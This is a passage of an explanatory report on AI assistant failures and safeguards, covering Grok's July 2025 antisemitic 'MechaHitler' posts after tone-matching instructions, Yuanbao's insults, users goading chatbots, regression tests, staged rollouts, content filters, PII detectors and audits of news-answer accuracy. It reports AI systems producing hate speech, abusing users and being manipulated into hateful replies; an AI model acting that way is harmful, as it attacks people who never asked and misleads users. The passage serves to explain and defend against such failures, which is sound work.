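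A second change followed at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July. By xAI's account, an update to the software that prepares Grok's input began adding eleven instructions that the company no longer meant to use. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the three that xAI later blamed. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

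On 8 July Grok was replying to posts about floods in Texas that had killed children at a Christian summer camp. An account under the name Cindy Steinberg, apparently run by a troll, had called the dead children "future fascists". Grok responded to the surname with "every damn time", an antisemitic meme about Jewish names. A user then asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with "this problem". Grok chose Hitler, and when a user asked why he would be effective, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps, as Czopek recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character.

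The instruction to match a post's tone helps explain how this escalated. In a hateful thread, a hateful reply matches the tone best. Once posted, that reply becomes part of the thread and may enter Grok's context window the next time someone tags it. xAI said the instructions had made Grok reinforce hate speech already in a thread when it should have refused to join in. Corrections didn't reliably stop the hateful replies. According to CBS News, Grok posted several times that it had misidentified the woman it called Steinberg, but then continued making antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation.

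xAI said it noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July. It disabled the public replies at 3.13 p.m., when the faulty update had been live for just over 16 hours. To find the cause, its staff removed instructions and compared the results. They deleted the whole added set, then tested Grok again on simulations of the threads that had set it off. The company apologised that Friday night and said that the underlying language model was not the cause.

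The old instructions can't have caused a post that Grok made on 6 July, the day before the faulty update, though the weekend's new instructions may have contributed. In that post, which MobileSyrup reproduced, Grok relayed a conspiracy theory about Jewish leaders in Hollywood. The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* describes a similar exchange, in which a user asked whether "a particular group" ran Hollywood and inserted subversive themes, and Grok answered yes and named Jewish executives.

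Outsiders also doubted that instructions alone could have such an effect. Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, told Engadget in *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that he thought a change in training was a more likely cause. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected that xAI had quietly launched its next model, Grok 4, before it was ready, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. Both spoke before xAI disclosed the old instructions, so the explanation they doubted was weaker than the one xAI eventually gave. But Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative reported.

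The two explanations are compatible. The same model behaved much better the week before, so unless xAI had secretly replaced it, something other than its original training must have triggered the posts. But a model with stronger refusal training might have refused to praise Hitler even when instructed to match the tone of a thread. Outsiders can't measure how much the instruction and the training each contributed, because xAI disclosed little about how it trained Grok, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* points out.

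The Decoder also criticises the correction. On 8 July, xAI had removed the weekend's line about politically incorrect claims, but the revised instructions contained a similar line that now required empirical evidence. xAI had blamed other lines for the worst posts, so including a similar line may be less contradictory than it looks.

### Rare insults and long conversations

In January 2026, a user asked Yuanbao, an assistant from the Chinese company Tencent, to debug and change some code. Yuanbao's replies included "get lost" and "Can't you debug it yourself?" According to the user's account in The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026), it produced insults twice within two hours, although the requests contained no prohibited or sensitive language. TechNode (2026) reported that Tencent called this a low-probability error and said that neither the user's actions nor human intervention had caused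 it.

A model can make rare errors of this kind because it usually picks its words partly at random. If one reply in a million were abusive, an assistant that wrote 20 million replies a day would insult about 20 people daily. But chance alone is a poor explanation for insulting the same person twice. At that rate, someone who received 50 more replies after the first insult would have only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a second. Something in the conversation probably made insults more likely, perhaps the first insult, which stayed in the context window, or the repeated requests for changes, which may often have come before irritable replies in the training text.

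The conversation also seems to have contributed to a case the next month. A man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a festive New Year picture and requested several changes. The assistant eventually replaced the greeting with an obscene insult about his mother. TechNode reported that Tencent blamed abnormal output during "multi-turn interactions", meaning conversations with several exchanges. As a conversation grows, the operator's instructions make up a smaller share of the text in the context window, and recent exchanges may influence the next reply more.

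An assistant's tone can drift in friendlier conversations too. In August 2026, a journalist chatting with ChatGPT about an animated series used phrases like "God damn", and the assistant then introduced a stronger swear word, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately*. The journalist's colleagues had noticed the same habit. Many adults wouldn't mind, but the same drift would be a problem in a bank's customer service chat. An operator can limit drift by automatically starting a new conversation after a set number of replies.

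### When users provoke the assistant

Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated", as Axios reported in *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). This defence has some merit, since neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust, according to Michigan Public. Messing agreed that developers can't fully protect a model against people determined to manipulate it, though he didn't think manipulation explained all of the posts. Operators can also argue that a person who asks for an insult is rarely hurt by getting one. DPD's swearing chatbot, for example, mainly harmed DPD itself.

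On a public platform, people who didn't prompt an AI assistant can also read its replies. Jewish users of X could see Grok's Nazi references without having asked it for anything. Engadget reported that Grok made some of these references unprompted.

Provocation was also easy to foresee. Tay had failed on the same platform nine years earlier, when it was called Twitter, and people routinely ask Grok to be rude. *Asking Grok* (2026) examined 169,137 requests and replies from March to May 2025 and includes humour among its categories of request, with "Based on my posts, roast me" as an example. xAI lists humour among Grok's typical uses. An operator that offers such humour should expect some users to ask for mockery of an ethnic group, and should ensure that the assistant can tease people about their posts without attacking their ancestry.

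The distinction between accident and misuse that applies to requests for home addresses works fairly well here too. DPD's customer made a plain request without any trick, so the swearing counts as an accident in normal operation. The user who asked Grok to name a historical figure to deal with Jews probably wanted a hateful answer, which would make the exchange misuse. But xAI was also at fault for making such an answer so easy to get. If the previous version would have declined the same question, the update caused the difference, whatever the user's motives.

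### Testing and reversing changes

An operator can make that comparison before it releases an update. In a regression test, it runs a fixed set of conversations through both the current version and the proposed one, and holds back the change if abusive replies become more common. The set should include everyday questions, hostile threads, long and frustrating exchanges, and questions about ethnic and religious groups. In August 2026, Google's AI Overviews gave overtly racist answers about being alone with certain groups of people, according to *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* (Tangermann and Christian, 2026). After an incident, the operator expands the set with the conversations that caused it.

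Because replies vary, testing each conversation once isn't enough. Suppose a new instruction makes the assistant abusive in 1 per cent of its replies to a hostile thread. The chance that 100 runs will all contain no abuse is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. With 300 runs, it falls to about 5 per cent. Either test would almost certainly miss a fault that affects one reply in a million.

The test also has to use the complete input the model will receive. In May 2025, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. Czopek reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions, started publishing them, and promised to prevent employees from changing them without review. But checking the published instructions in July wouldn't have revealed the lines that other software was adding to the input.

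A staged release limits the damage from faults that testing misses. Suppose an assistant writes a million replies a day and an update makes one in 1,000 abusive. Over 16 hours, a full release would produce about 670 abusive replies, while a release to 1 per cent of users would produce about seven. Seven should be enough for staff to notice if they are monitoring replies. But a trial that reveals no problems doesn't prove that an update is safe, because a small group may include few of the people who provoke a chatbot once they hear that it is misbehaving.

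Operators can also limit what the assistant reads. Grok 4 has no surname, and when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme, according to xAI's explanation in Willison's *15th July 2025* (2025). The search had returned the previous week's offensive posts. An operator could exclude posts about the assistant from its searches, or give it only the post a user asks about instead of the whole thread, but an assistant often needs the thread to understand the question. Sending replies privately would let the assistant read the thread and keep an abusive answer from a wider audience, but people who tag Grok to settle an argument usually want others to see the result.

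The operator also needs to be able to reverse a change quickly. VentureBeat reported that in February 2025 an xAI employee, without asking for confirmation, told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction as soon as users pointed it out, which was easy because the fault lay in a single known line. In July, several changes came close together, and the line xAI removed first wasn't one of those it later blamed.

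An operator can avoid this delay by saving each working version of the instructions, software and model together, and restoring the last good one before looking for the cause. If xAI had restored Monday afternoon's version when it noticed the posts on Tuesday morning, it would probably have stopped the worst of them several hours sooner. Grok might still have repeated the Hollywood conspiracy theory, because that version already included the weekend's instructions.

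## Content filters and personal-data detectors

A content filter is a program, separate from the model, that checks a user's message or a draft answer. Even a list of swear words would probably have caught the DPD chatbot's expletive. Personal details are harder to catch, because nobody can list every private phone number and address.

Suppose a tenant asks a housing association's assistant who to ring about a broken lift. The draft answer reads, "Call the caretaker, Priya Shah, on 07700 900123. She lives at 14 Alder Close." The tenant needs the caretaker's work number but should not be given her home address.

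### Word lists, patterns and checksums

The simplest filter compares the text with a list of forbidden words or names. It is fast, and the operator can always see why it blocked something. But if it also matches parts of words, it blocks harmless ones. Websites have rejected the town name Scunthorpe, for example, because it contains an obscenity. Matching only whole words avoids this problem but lets misspelled insults through.

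Pattern matching searches for a format rather than particular words. A rule such as "07 followed by nine digits" finds most British mobile numbers, but it also flags any order number with the same format.

Some numbers contain a check digit, which lets a program rule out most coincidences. Payment cards use the Luhn check. It works like this on 5555 5555 5555 4444, a number that payment companies publish for testing:

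1. Double every second digit, starting with the second from the right. Two 4s become 8 and six 5s become 10.
2. Subtract 9 from any result above 9, so each 10 becomes 1. The doubled digits now add up to 2 × 8 + 6 × 1 = 22.
3. Add the digits left alone, which are two 4s and six 5s, or 38.
4. Divide the total by 10. Since 22 + 38 = 60, there is no remainder and the number passes.

Changing any single digit makes the number fail the check. A random 16-digit number passes one time in ten, so the check rules out about nine in ten of the harmless reference numbers that a pattern alone would mistake for cards. Good detectors also look at the length and the first few digits, which vary between card networks. The software company TrueFoundry points out, for instance, that American Express numbers have 15 digits.

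A number can pass the Luhn check without being a card number. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) gives the example "Your order number is 4111 1111 1111 1111", which contains a number that passes. In "My credit card number ends in 4327", the digits do come from a card, but there are too few of them to check. Phone numbers have no check digit, so the check can't be used on them.

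### Detectors that use the surrounding words

Named-entity recognition uses a trained model to identify names, places and similar items from their context. Presidio, an open-source program that Microsoft originally developed, combines such a model with pattern matching. Many such systems also look for nearby words that support a match, such as "card" or "payment" beside a long number.

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a detector small enough to run on a laptop. It marks names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, began offering it to customers in July, according to AWS's *OpenAI privacy-filter for PII detection and masking is now available* (2026).

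For each token, Privacy Filter calculates the probability that the token begins, continues or ends a personal detail of each kind, is a complete detail by itself, or is ordinary text, according to its model card (OpenAI, 2026). It then chooses the best sequence of labels. In "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St", suppose "Ben" has a probability of 0.6 of beginning a longer name and 0.3 of being a complete one, while "Morgan" has a probability of 0.5 of being ordinary text and 0.4 of ending a name (invented figures). Choosing the most likely label for each word separately would produce a name that begins but never ends, so the program compares only valid sequences. Treating both words as one name scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, while treating "Ben" as the whole name scores 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the program marks both words as one name.

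The operator can adjust this second step to make the detector start marking text more or less readily. Marking more text raises recall, the share of real disclosures that a filter catches, but usually lowers precision, the share of alarms that are correct.

Context makes a large difference. OpenAI tested the detector on short artificial examples, some with a clue such as "this is my home landline number" and some with only the detail itself.

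| Share found | No clue | Clue after the detail | Clue before the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers | 32% | 57% | 92% |
| Addresses | 21% | 37% | 41% |

If these figures held for the housing association's assistant, Privacy Filter would probably find the caretaker's phone number, which the tenant needs, and miss her home address. It does much better on longer texts. On a standard collection of artificial documents, it found 98 per cent of the personal text, and 94 per cent of the text it flagged was personal.

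### Trained classifiers and written policies

An insult may contain no personal details, so operators use a safety classifier to catch it. A developer collects thousands of texts, labels each one as acceptable or not under a policy, and trains a model on them. The classifier then scores new text for, say, harassment, and the operator flags text that scores above a threshold. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier never receives the policy and learns the rule only from the labeled examples. A new rule therefore requires new examples and more training.

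Meta's Llama Guard is a language model trained as a content filter. It takes a conversation and a list of hazard categories, and outputs "safe" or "unsafe", with a code for each category that applies.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard accepts any policy the operator writes. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page, *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the software puts the policy in the model's instructions and adds the text to check. The model writes out its reasoning and finishes with either "VIOLATION" or "SAFE", and the software acts on that last word. The operator can change a rule by editing a sentence of the policy. OpenAI has also published ready-made policies for services used by teenagers, covering subjects such as dangerous challenges and romantic role play.

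New York City could have given such a model the rule "An answer is a violation if it says an employer may keep any part of workers' tips". That rule would probably have stopped one of MyCity's worst answers, but somebody would have had to think of including it.

According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-safeguard, which works by reading a policy, is slow and takes a lot of computing power to run on everything, and a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it. In some recent launches, OpenAI devoted up to 16 per cent of total computing power to this kind of checking. Production systems often combine patterns, entity recognition and classifiers, according to *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026).

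### From an alarm to an action

An operator can run filters on the user's message, retrieved documents, the draft answer and saved logs. If the assistant displays its reasoning, that text needs checking too, because it can contain personal details that the final answer leaves out. The table shows the operator's options when a filter flags something, using the caretaker's details as the example.

| Action | What the tenant sees | Drawback |
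|---|---|---|
| Block | "Sorry, I can't answer that." | The tenant doesn't learn whom to ring. |
| Redact | "Call the caretaker, ████, on ████. She lives at ████." | The work number disappears too. |
| Use placeholders | "Call the caretaker, [NAME], on [PHONE]. She lives at [ADDRESS]." | The tenant knows what is missing but still can't ring. |
| Rewrite | "Call the caretaker on 07700 900123." | The model doing the rewriting can make new mistakes. |
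| Send to a person | Nothing until a member of staff replies | The tenant waits and the association pays for the time. |

Rewriting gives the tenant the best answer, but it requires a decision about which details belong there. Redaction needs only a detector.

Placeholders are more useful in text sent to the model. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to summarise a dispute between two tenants. The association's software can replace their names with [PERSON_1] and [PERSON_2], send the text to an outside model, and put the real names back into the summary. The list matching names to placeholders never leaves the association's computers. A thief who copied requests at the supplier, as happened in the breaches that Dragos found, would get the dispute without the names.

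*SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that blocks high-risk messages, such as one containing a working password, asks the user to confirm medium-risk messages, and replaces low-risk details with placeholders. Asking for confirmation makes sense when an employee is about to send the company's own information to a model, but not for the caretaker's address, because the tenant would be the one confirming and is the person who shouldn't see it.

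Redaction can also remove the main point of a message. OpenAI demonstrated Privacy Filter on a business email confirming that a product launch was "scheduled for September 18, 2026". The filter replaced the launch date with a private-date placeholder and a project file number with an account-number placeholder, although neither identifies a person. Someone reading the processed email would not learn the launch date, which was the main thing the email was sent to confirm.

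### Checking an answer while the user reads it

Most assistants display an answer as the model writes it. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, a filter that waits for a complete 400-token draft leaves the user looking at an empty screen for eight seconds.

The operator can instead hold back only the most recent part of the answer. At each stage of its calculation, Privacy Filter uses up to 128 tokens on either side of the one it is labelling. Holding back 128 tokens would delay the display by about 2.6 seconds. With a shorter delay, the detector would miss some clues that come after a detail, and with no delay it would miss them all. In OpenAI's test, the detector found 57 per cent of phone numbers when the clue followed the number, but only 32 per cent when there was no clue.

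A filter that checks text in blocks can miss a detail split between two of them. If one block ends with "07700 9" and the next starts with "00123", neither contains the whole phone number. The blocks therefore have to overlap by at least the length of the longest detail the filter is meant to find.

OpenAI sometimes runs its slower check while displaying the answer, so the user doesn't have to wait and the company can step in if the check finds a problem. This can stop a long abusive reply halfway through, but it is much less useful for an address, which the user may read or copy in a second. A sensible compromise would be to display ordinary prose immediately and pause only when a run of digits or a possible address begins. An agent that sends an email doesn't have this problem, because the recipient sees the message only after it is sent.

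### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of an assistant's answers discloses something it shouldn't. The filter has a recall of 95 per cent and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless answers. A million answers contain 100 disclosures, of which the filter catches 95. They also contain 999,900 harmless answers, of which it flags 9,999. Its precision is

95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94 per cent.

So about 99 of every 100 alarms are false. In a test with 100 disclosures and 100 harmless answers, the same filter would catch 95 disclosures and wrongly flag one harmless answer, for a precision of 99 per cent. The difference comes entirely from how rare disclosures are in ordinary use. To reach 50 per cent precision there while still catching 95 per cent of disclosures, the filter would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless answer in 10,500.

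A precision below 1 per cent can still be acceptable. This filter flags about 105 harmless answers for each disclosure it catches, so blocking everything it flags does more good than harm only if a disclosure is more than about 105 times as bad as a lost answer. That may well be true for a private home address but is unlikely for a work phone number.

A second check on the flagged answers can remove most of the false alarms. The table shows the results if this check confirms 90 per cent of the real disclosures that reach it and clears either 98 or 80 per cent of the false alarms.

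| | Disclosures caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Second check clears 98% of false alarms | 86 | 200 | 30% |
| Second check clears 80% of false alarms | 86 | 2,000 | 4% |

At one minute per alarm, staff would need 168 hours to review every alarm from the first filter alone. Adding the better second check would reduce this to less than five hours, but nine more disclosures would get through. Operators may see results closer to the third row, because the harmless answers that the first filter wrongly flags are often difficult for the second one too.

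Using two checks also takes less computing time than running the slow one on everything. If the slow check takes two seconds per answer, checking all million answers would take 23 days of computing, while checking only those the first filter flagged would take under six hours. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers with high recall to select answers for review by a slower model that reads the policy.

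Hsu and Berlin, of Cisco, designed their detector to be the first of several checks. It takes about 20 milliseconds to process a text, compared with 174 for Privacy Filter on the same hardware. They set its thresholds on 100,000 real chatbot conversations, which give a more realistic measure of false alarms than a test full of personal data. For each of 12 kinds of number or address, they allowed the detector to wrongly flag at most 0.1 per cent of conversations. If the false alarms for each kind fell on different conversations, the total could reach 1.2 per cent, slightly higher than the rate for the filter in the example.

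### Test results and over-blocking

Detectors tend to do worse on unfamiliar material. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) tested the detector of that name on 32 collections of text. On one collection of artificial personal data, it had 86 per cent precision and 85 per cent recall. On artificial medical consultations, recall was similar at 82 per cent, but precision fell to 32 per cent, so about two in three alarms were false. This comparison is somewhat harsh on the detector, because only details about the writer count as personal data in the medical collection. Masking a doctor's name there is scored as an error, though a hospital might want it masked.

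In tests by Desai and colleagues, their system flagged 78.6 per cent of harmless business texts, largely because it treated ordinary mentions of internal projects as secrets. The figures imply 22 texts out of 28, a very small sample. The paper's summary gives a false-alarm rate below 12 per cent, which its results table contradicts. A plain keyword list did better on the same texts, catching every unsafe one and flagging half of the harmless ones.

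Older detectors miss many of the details that can do the most damage. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on 1,000 artificial records in 25 languages. Presidio found 7 per cent of the most sensitive details, which included health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth. Privacy Filter found 57 per cent, GPT-4.1 74 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 77 per cent. Presidio also found only 2 per cent of partial details, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number, while the two general-purpose models found 78 and 84 per cent. Large models are much better detectors, but they are slower, and an operator that doesn't run its own has to send the personal data to another company for checking.

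Published recall also depends on what the testers count as personal data. Hsu and Berlin scored the same output of their detector against the texts' original labels and against their own. Its recall for social security numbers was 24 per cent under the original labels and 92 per cent under their own. The original labels often counted numbers that nothing in the sentence identified, such as the passport number in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" Hsu and Berlin's labels favour their detector because it was trained on the same definitions, but it also had the highest recall in 9 of 14 comparisons under the original labels.

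### Languages other than English

In Hsu and Berlin's tests, their detector found every English card, social security or tax number included in both sets of labels, and about 65 per cent of those in Hindi and Telugu. NVIDIA's detector found 66 per cent in English and 41 per cent in Hindi.

Evidence on how well Privacy Filter works is conflicting. OpenAI reports that the filter found 89 per cent of personal details in Russian and 86 per cent in Arabic. Uppala tested it on people's names in encyclopaedic text using F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Privacy Filter scored 0.40 in English but only 0.04 in Persian, which uses the Arabic script, and 0.03 in Ukrainian.

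The difference probably comes partly from the texts. OpenAI's artificial sentences contained obvious private details, while encyclopaedias mostly name public figures, whom Privacy Filter is designed to leave alone. That would lower the score in every language, though, so it doesn't explain why Ukrainian did so much worse than English. Uppala thinks a shortage of training text in some languages is a more likely explanation than difficulty with scripts that the model has to split into more pieces. The model split Bengali words into more pieces than Ukrainian ones but did better on Bengali.

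An operator that serves people in several languages needs to test the filter in each of them. If English makes up 95 per cent of the traffic, a filter could miss every disclosure in the other languages and still have an overall recall above 90 per cent.

### What a filter cannot judge

A filter that receives only the text can't tell whether the person asking is entitled to it. A caretaker's address, for example, would be fine to give to the payroll officer who posts her tax forms, but not to everyone. Entitlement therefore has to be checked before the model writes anything, through permission trimming, which withholds from the model any documents the user isn't allowed to see.

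A filter also cannot easily tell whether a phone number is private. Hsu and Berlin chose to flag organisations' numbers as well as private people's, including the housing association's repairs line, and leave the decision to other software. OpenAI designed Privacy Filter to mark only numbers that belong to private people, which it judges from clues in the text. Those clues can be false. Meta's assistant in WhatsApp, for example, gave a traveller a private man's mobile number as a train company's helpline. A detector that read "the helpline is" before the number might well let it through because of the assistant's own mistake.

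Which personal details an assistant needs also depends on the user's question. An assistant drafting a reference, for example, needs the employee's name but not the home address beside it in the file. *PII-Bench* (Shen et al., 2026) found that current models detect personal data adequately but are much worse at identifying which details a question requires, especially when a text concerns several people.

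These detectors don't check whether statements about the law are correct. "You may refuse cash" contains no personal data or abuse, but it is true only in some places. A grounding checker could compare it with the law if retrieval had found the right page. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter is not "a legal determination system", so a document may still be unlawful to release even if the filter flags nothing in it.

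Some answers identify a person without a name or number. Suppose a town has 20 vets, ten of whom are women, and only one of those has twins. An assistant that mentions "a vet", "she" and "her twins" in three separate replies has identified her to anyone who knows the town. A detector that checks each reply separately would pass all three. Lee, Park and Son address this in *Early Detection of Re-Identification Risk in Multi-Turn Dialogues* by adding up the evidence about each person over the whole conversation. Even then, the software would need to know how many vets the town has, and a detail may identify someone only to their neighbours.

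### The names ChatGPT would not print

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT displayed an error message and ended the conversation when it had to write the name "David Mayer". Other names had the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), the cause was a fixed filter between the model and the user. Developers who used OpenAI's models directly could print the names.

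Hood's was probably the first name on the list. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely stated that he had gone to prison for bribery. He had in fact exposed misconduct at a company. OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Turley, a law professor, had complained publicly that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal about him. OpenAI didn't explain the list, but told The Guardian that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. It lifted that block in early December, but several of the others remained, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*.

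The block on Hood's name reliably stopped ChatGPT from naming him as a criminal, but it also stopped ChatGPT from identifying him as the whistleblower. Ars Technica pointed out that hundreds or thousands of people may be called David Mayer, and that a teacher with a pupil of that name couldn't use ChatGPT to sort a class list. The name could also interrupt an answer if it appeared on a web page ChatGPT was reading.

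A fixed block on a name may be reasonable for a few days after a serious complaint, while the developer looks for something better. A model that reads a written policy could instead stop only answers that say the Australian mayor Brian Hood committed bribery or went to prison, and allow true statements about him and anything about other people with his name. The model would sometimes make mistakes. The fixed block always caught the name, which has some value to a person who has already suffered from a false accusation.

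### Which incidents a filter could have stopped

Filters are best suited to incidents where the problem is visible in the text of the answer. The table applies this to cases from earlier sections.

| Incident | Could a filter have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| DPD's chatbot swearing | Yes. A word list would have been enough. |
| Grok praising Hitler | Mostly. A classifier should catch open praise, but may miss a coded phrase. |
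| Luda repeating bank account numbers | Often. Long numbers near words about banking are fairly easy to detect. |
| Assistants giving out home addresses | Sometimes. Detectors miss many addresses, though a request for one is itself a warning. |
| ChatGPT calling Arve Hjalmar Holmen a murderer | Possibly, with a rule about accusations of serious crime. |
| MyCity telling employers to take tips | Only with a written rule on that subject. |
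| Meta's assistant giving a private number as a helpline | Probably not. The answer looked like a correct one. |
| Copilot summarising emails marked confidential | Not reliably. The protection depended on the label, which a summary may not mention. |
| Chat titles, shared links and prompts leaking | No. The data didn't pass through a filter on answers. |

The Holmen case is the most debatable. A filter could hold back any answer that accuses a named person of a serious crime, but it would also block accurate answers about convicted politicians and historical murderers. The second check would therefore have to release the answer if it found a reliable source. No such source existed for Holmen, so the filter would have withheld the accusation. The same check might still release an accusation against an innocent man who shares his name with a real murderer, unless it also compared details such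 as age and home town.

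## Estimating how often assistants fail

Users or reporters noticed most of the incidents described so far. These incidents show that assistants fail, but not how often. To estimate a rate, a tester has to define a failure, choose a sample of questions, decide who or what will judge the answers, and choose a denominator, the number to divide the failures by. Testers get their questions in three main ways, and each leaves something out.

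| Method | Source of the questions | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's tests before release | A fixed set, often deliberately difficult | How often ordinary users will meet the failure |
| Outside audit | Realistic questions chosen by the auditors | Very rare failures, and those that depend on private files |
| Monitoring of live traffic | Real conversations | Failures that neither users nor software notice |

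### The European study of news answers

In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran this audit with the BBC and published it as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", and the organisers did not select them for difficulty. Without being told which assistant had written each answer, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own.

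The study found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of answers, or 81 per cent if minor problems are counted too. Twenty per cent of answers had a significant accuracy problem, meaning an error that could materially mislead a reader. The failure rate for the same set of answers therefore depends heavily on how failure is defined.

The definition of failure also affects how the assistants rank. Gemini had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, against 30 to 37 per cent for the others, mainly because of its poor sourcing. When only accuracy problems are counted, the rates for all four assistants were between 18 and 22 per cent. Copilot named Francis as the current Pope in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Gemini said a new British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, but the law banned selling and supplying them.

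Thirty questions are a small sample of what people ask about the news, however many journalists mark the answers. Excluding sourcing problems, 9 per cent of answers about the number of World Cup host countries had a significant problem, compared with 48 per cent of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?", so a different mix of questions would have changed the overall rate. Each prompt also asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few real users would do. The broadcasters' staff rechecked every problem that a journalist had rated significant, which would remove unfounded complaints but wouldn't find errors that the journalist had missed. Broadcasters also have a stake in the results because they compete with assistants for an audience.

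The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in its sample with a significant problem fell from 51 per cent (of 362 answers) to 37 per cent (of 237). If the answers are treated as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that fall is about 6 to 22 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 per cent, which could easily be chance. The second round also included fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly, so some of the improvement may have come from easier questions.

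### Later tests of news answers

The EBU doesn't appear to have published another round. In October 2025 it said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The 2025 figures were still in use in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six models with web search over 14 days in February 2026. They asked 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on each day's BBC News stories in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6 per cent right, GPT-5 got 85 per cent and the older GPT-4o mini got 69 per cent. Accuracy across all models was 79 per cent in Hindi and between 89 and 91 per cent in the other languages.

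Gemini therefore came last in the European study and first in this one. Google had replaced the model between the two studies, but the tests also measured different things. The journalists penalised a correct statement with a bad source, while Suzgun and colleagues gave it full credit. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions for this study, which may have helped Gemini slightly.

Small changes to the questions greatly reduced accuracy. On one day's questions, average accuracy fell from 87 to about 71 per cent when the models had to answer without a list of options. When the researchers changed a fact in the question, as a user who misremembered it might, models that had scored between 88 and 96 per cent dropped to between 19 and 70 per cent. In 9 per cent of the recorded errors, the model had found the right information but laid out its answer in a form that the scoring software couldn't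 read.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots only on false claims that are already spreading online. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that leading chatbots repeated such claims 35 per cent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. But the chatbots declined to answer 31 per cent of the prompts in 2024 and none in 2025. Among the prompts they answered, the rate rose from 26 per cent (18 ÷ 69) to 35 per cent, an increase of about a third. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate for 11 chatbots at more than 28 per cent in January 2026, based on ten false claims. None of these figures applies to ordinary questions, most of which don't involve a known falsehood.

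### Developers' own figures

Developers publish test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The news site Aigazine reported these error rates from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, released in late 2025. OpenAI used prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, and an AI grader with web access marked the answers.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major error |
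|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Aigazine described the improvement as roughly 30 to 40 per cent. In the table, it ranges from 21 per cent (from 7.3 to 5.8) to 47 per cent (from 1.5 to 0.8), depending on the column and the earlier model used for comparison.

Figures for disallowed content reflect ordinary use less closely. For GPT-5.6, released in 2026, OpenAI built its tests from difficult real conversations that its existing models had not handled ideally, and warned that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." The score is the share of answers that don't break the company's content policy, so it doesn't count needless refusals as failures.

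Some of these tests have covered privacy. In 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 Thinking scored slightly lower on personal data than the earlier model o3. But a test made up of improper requests would miss cases that begin with an ordinary request, such as when the traveller asked Meta's assistant for a train helpline.

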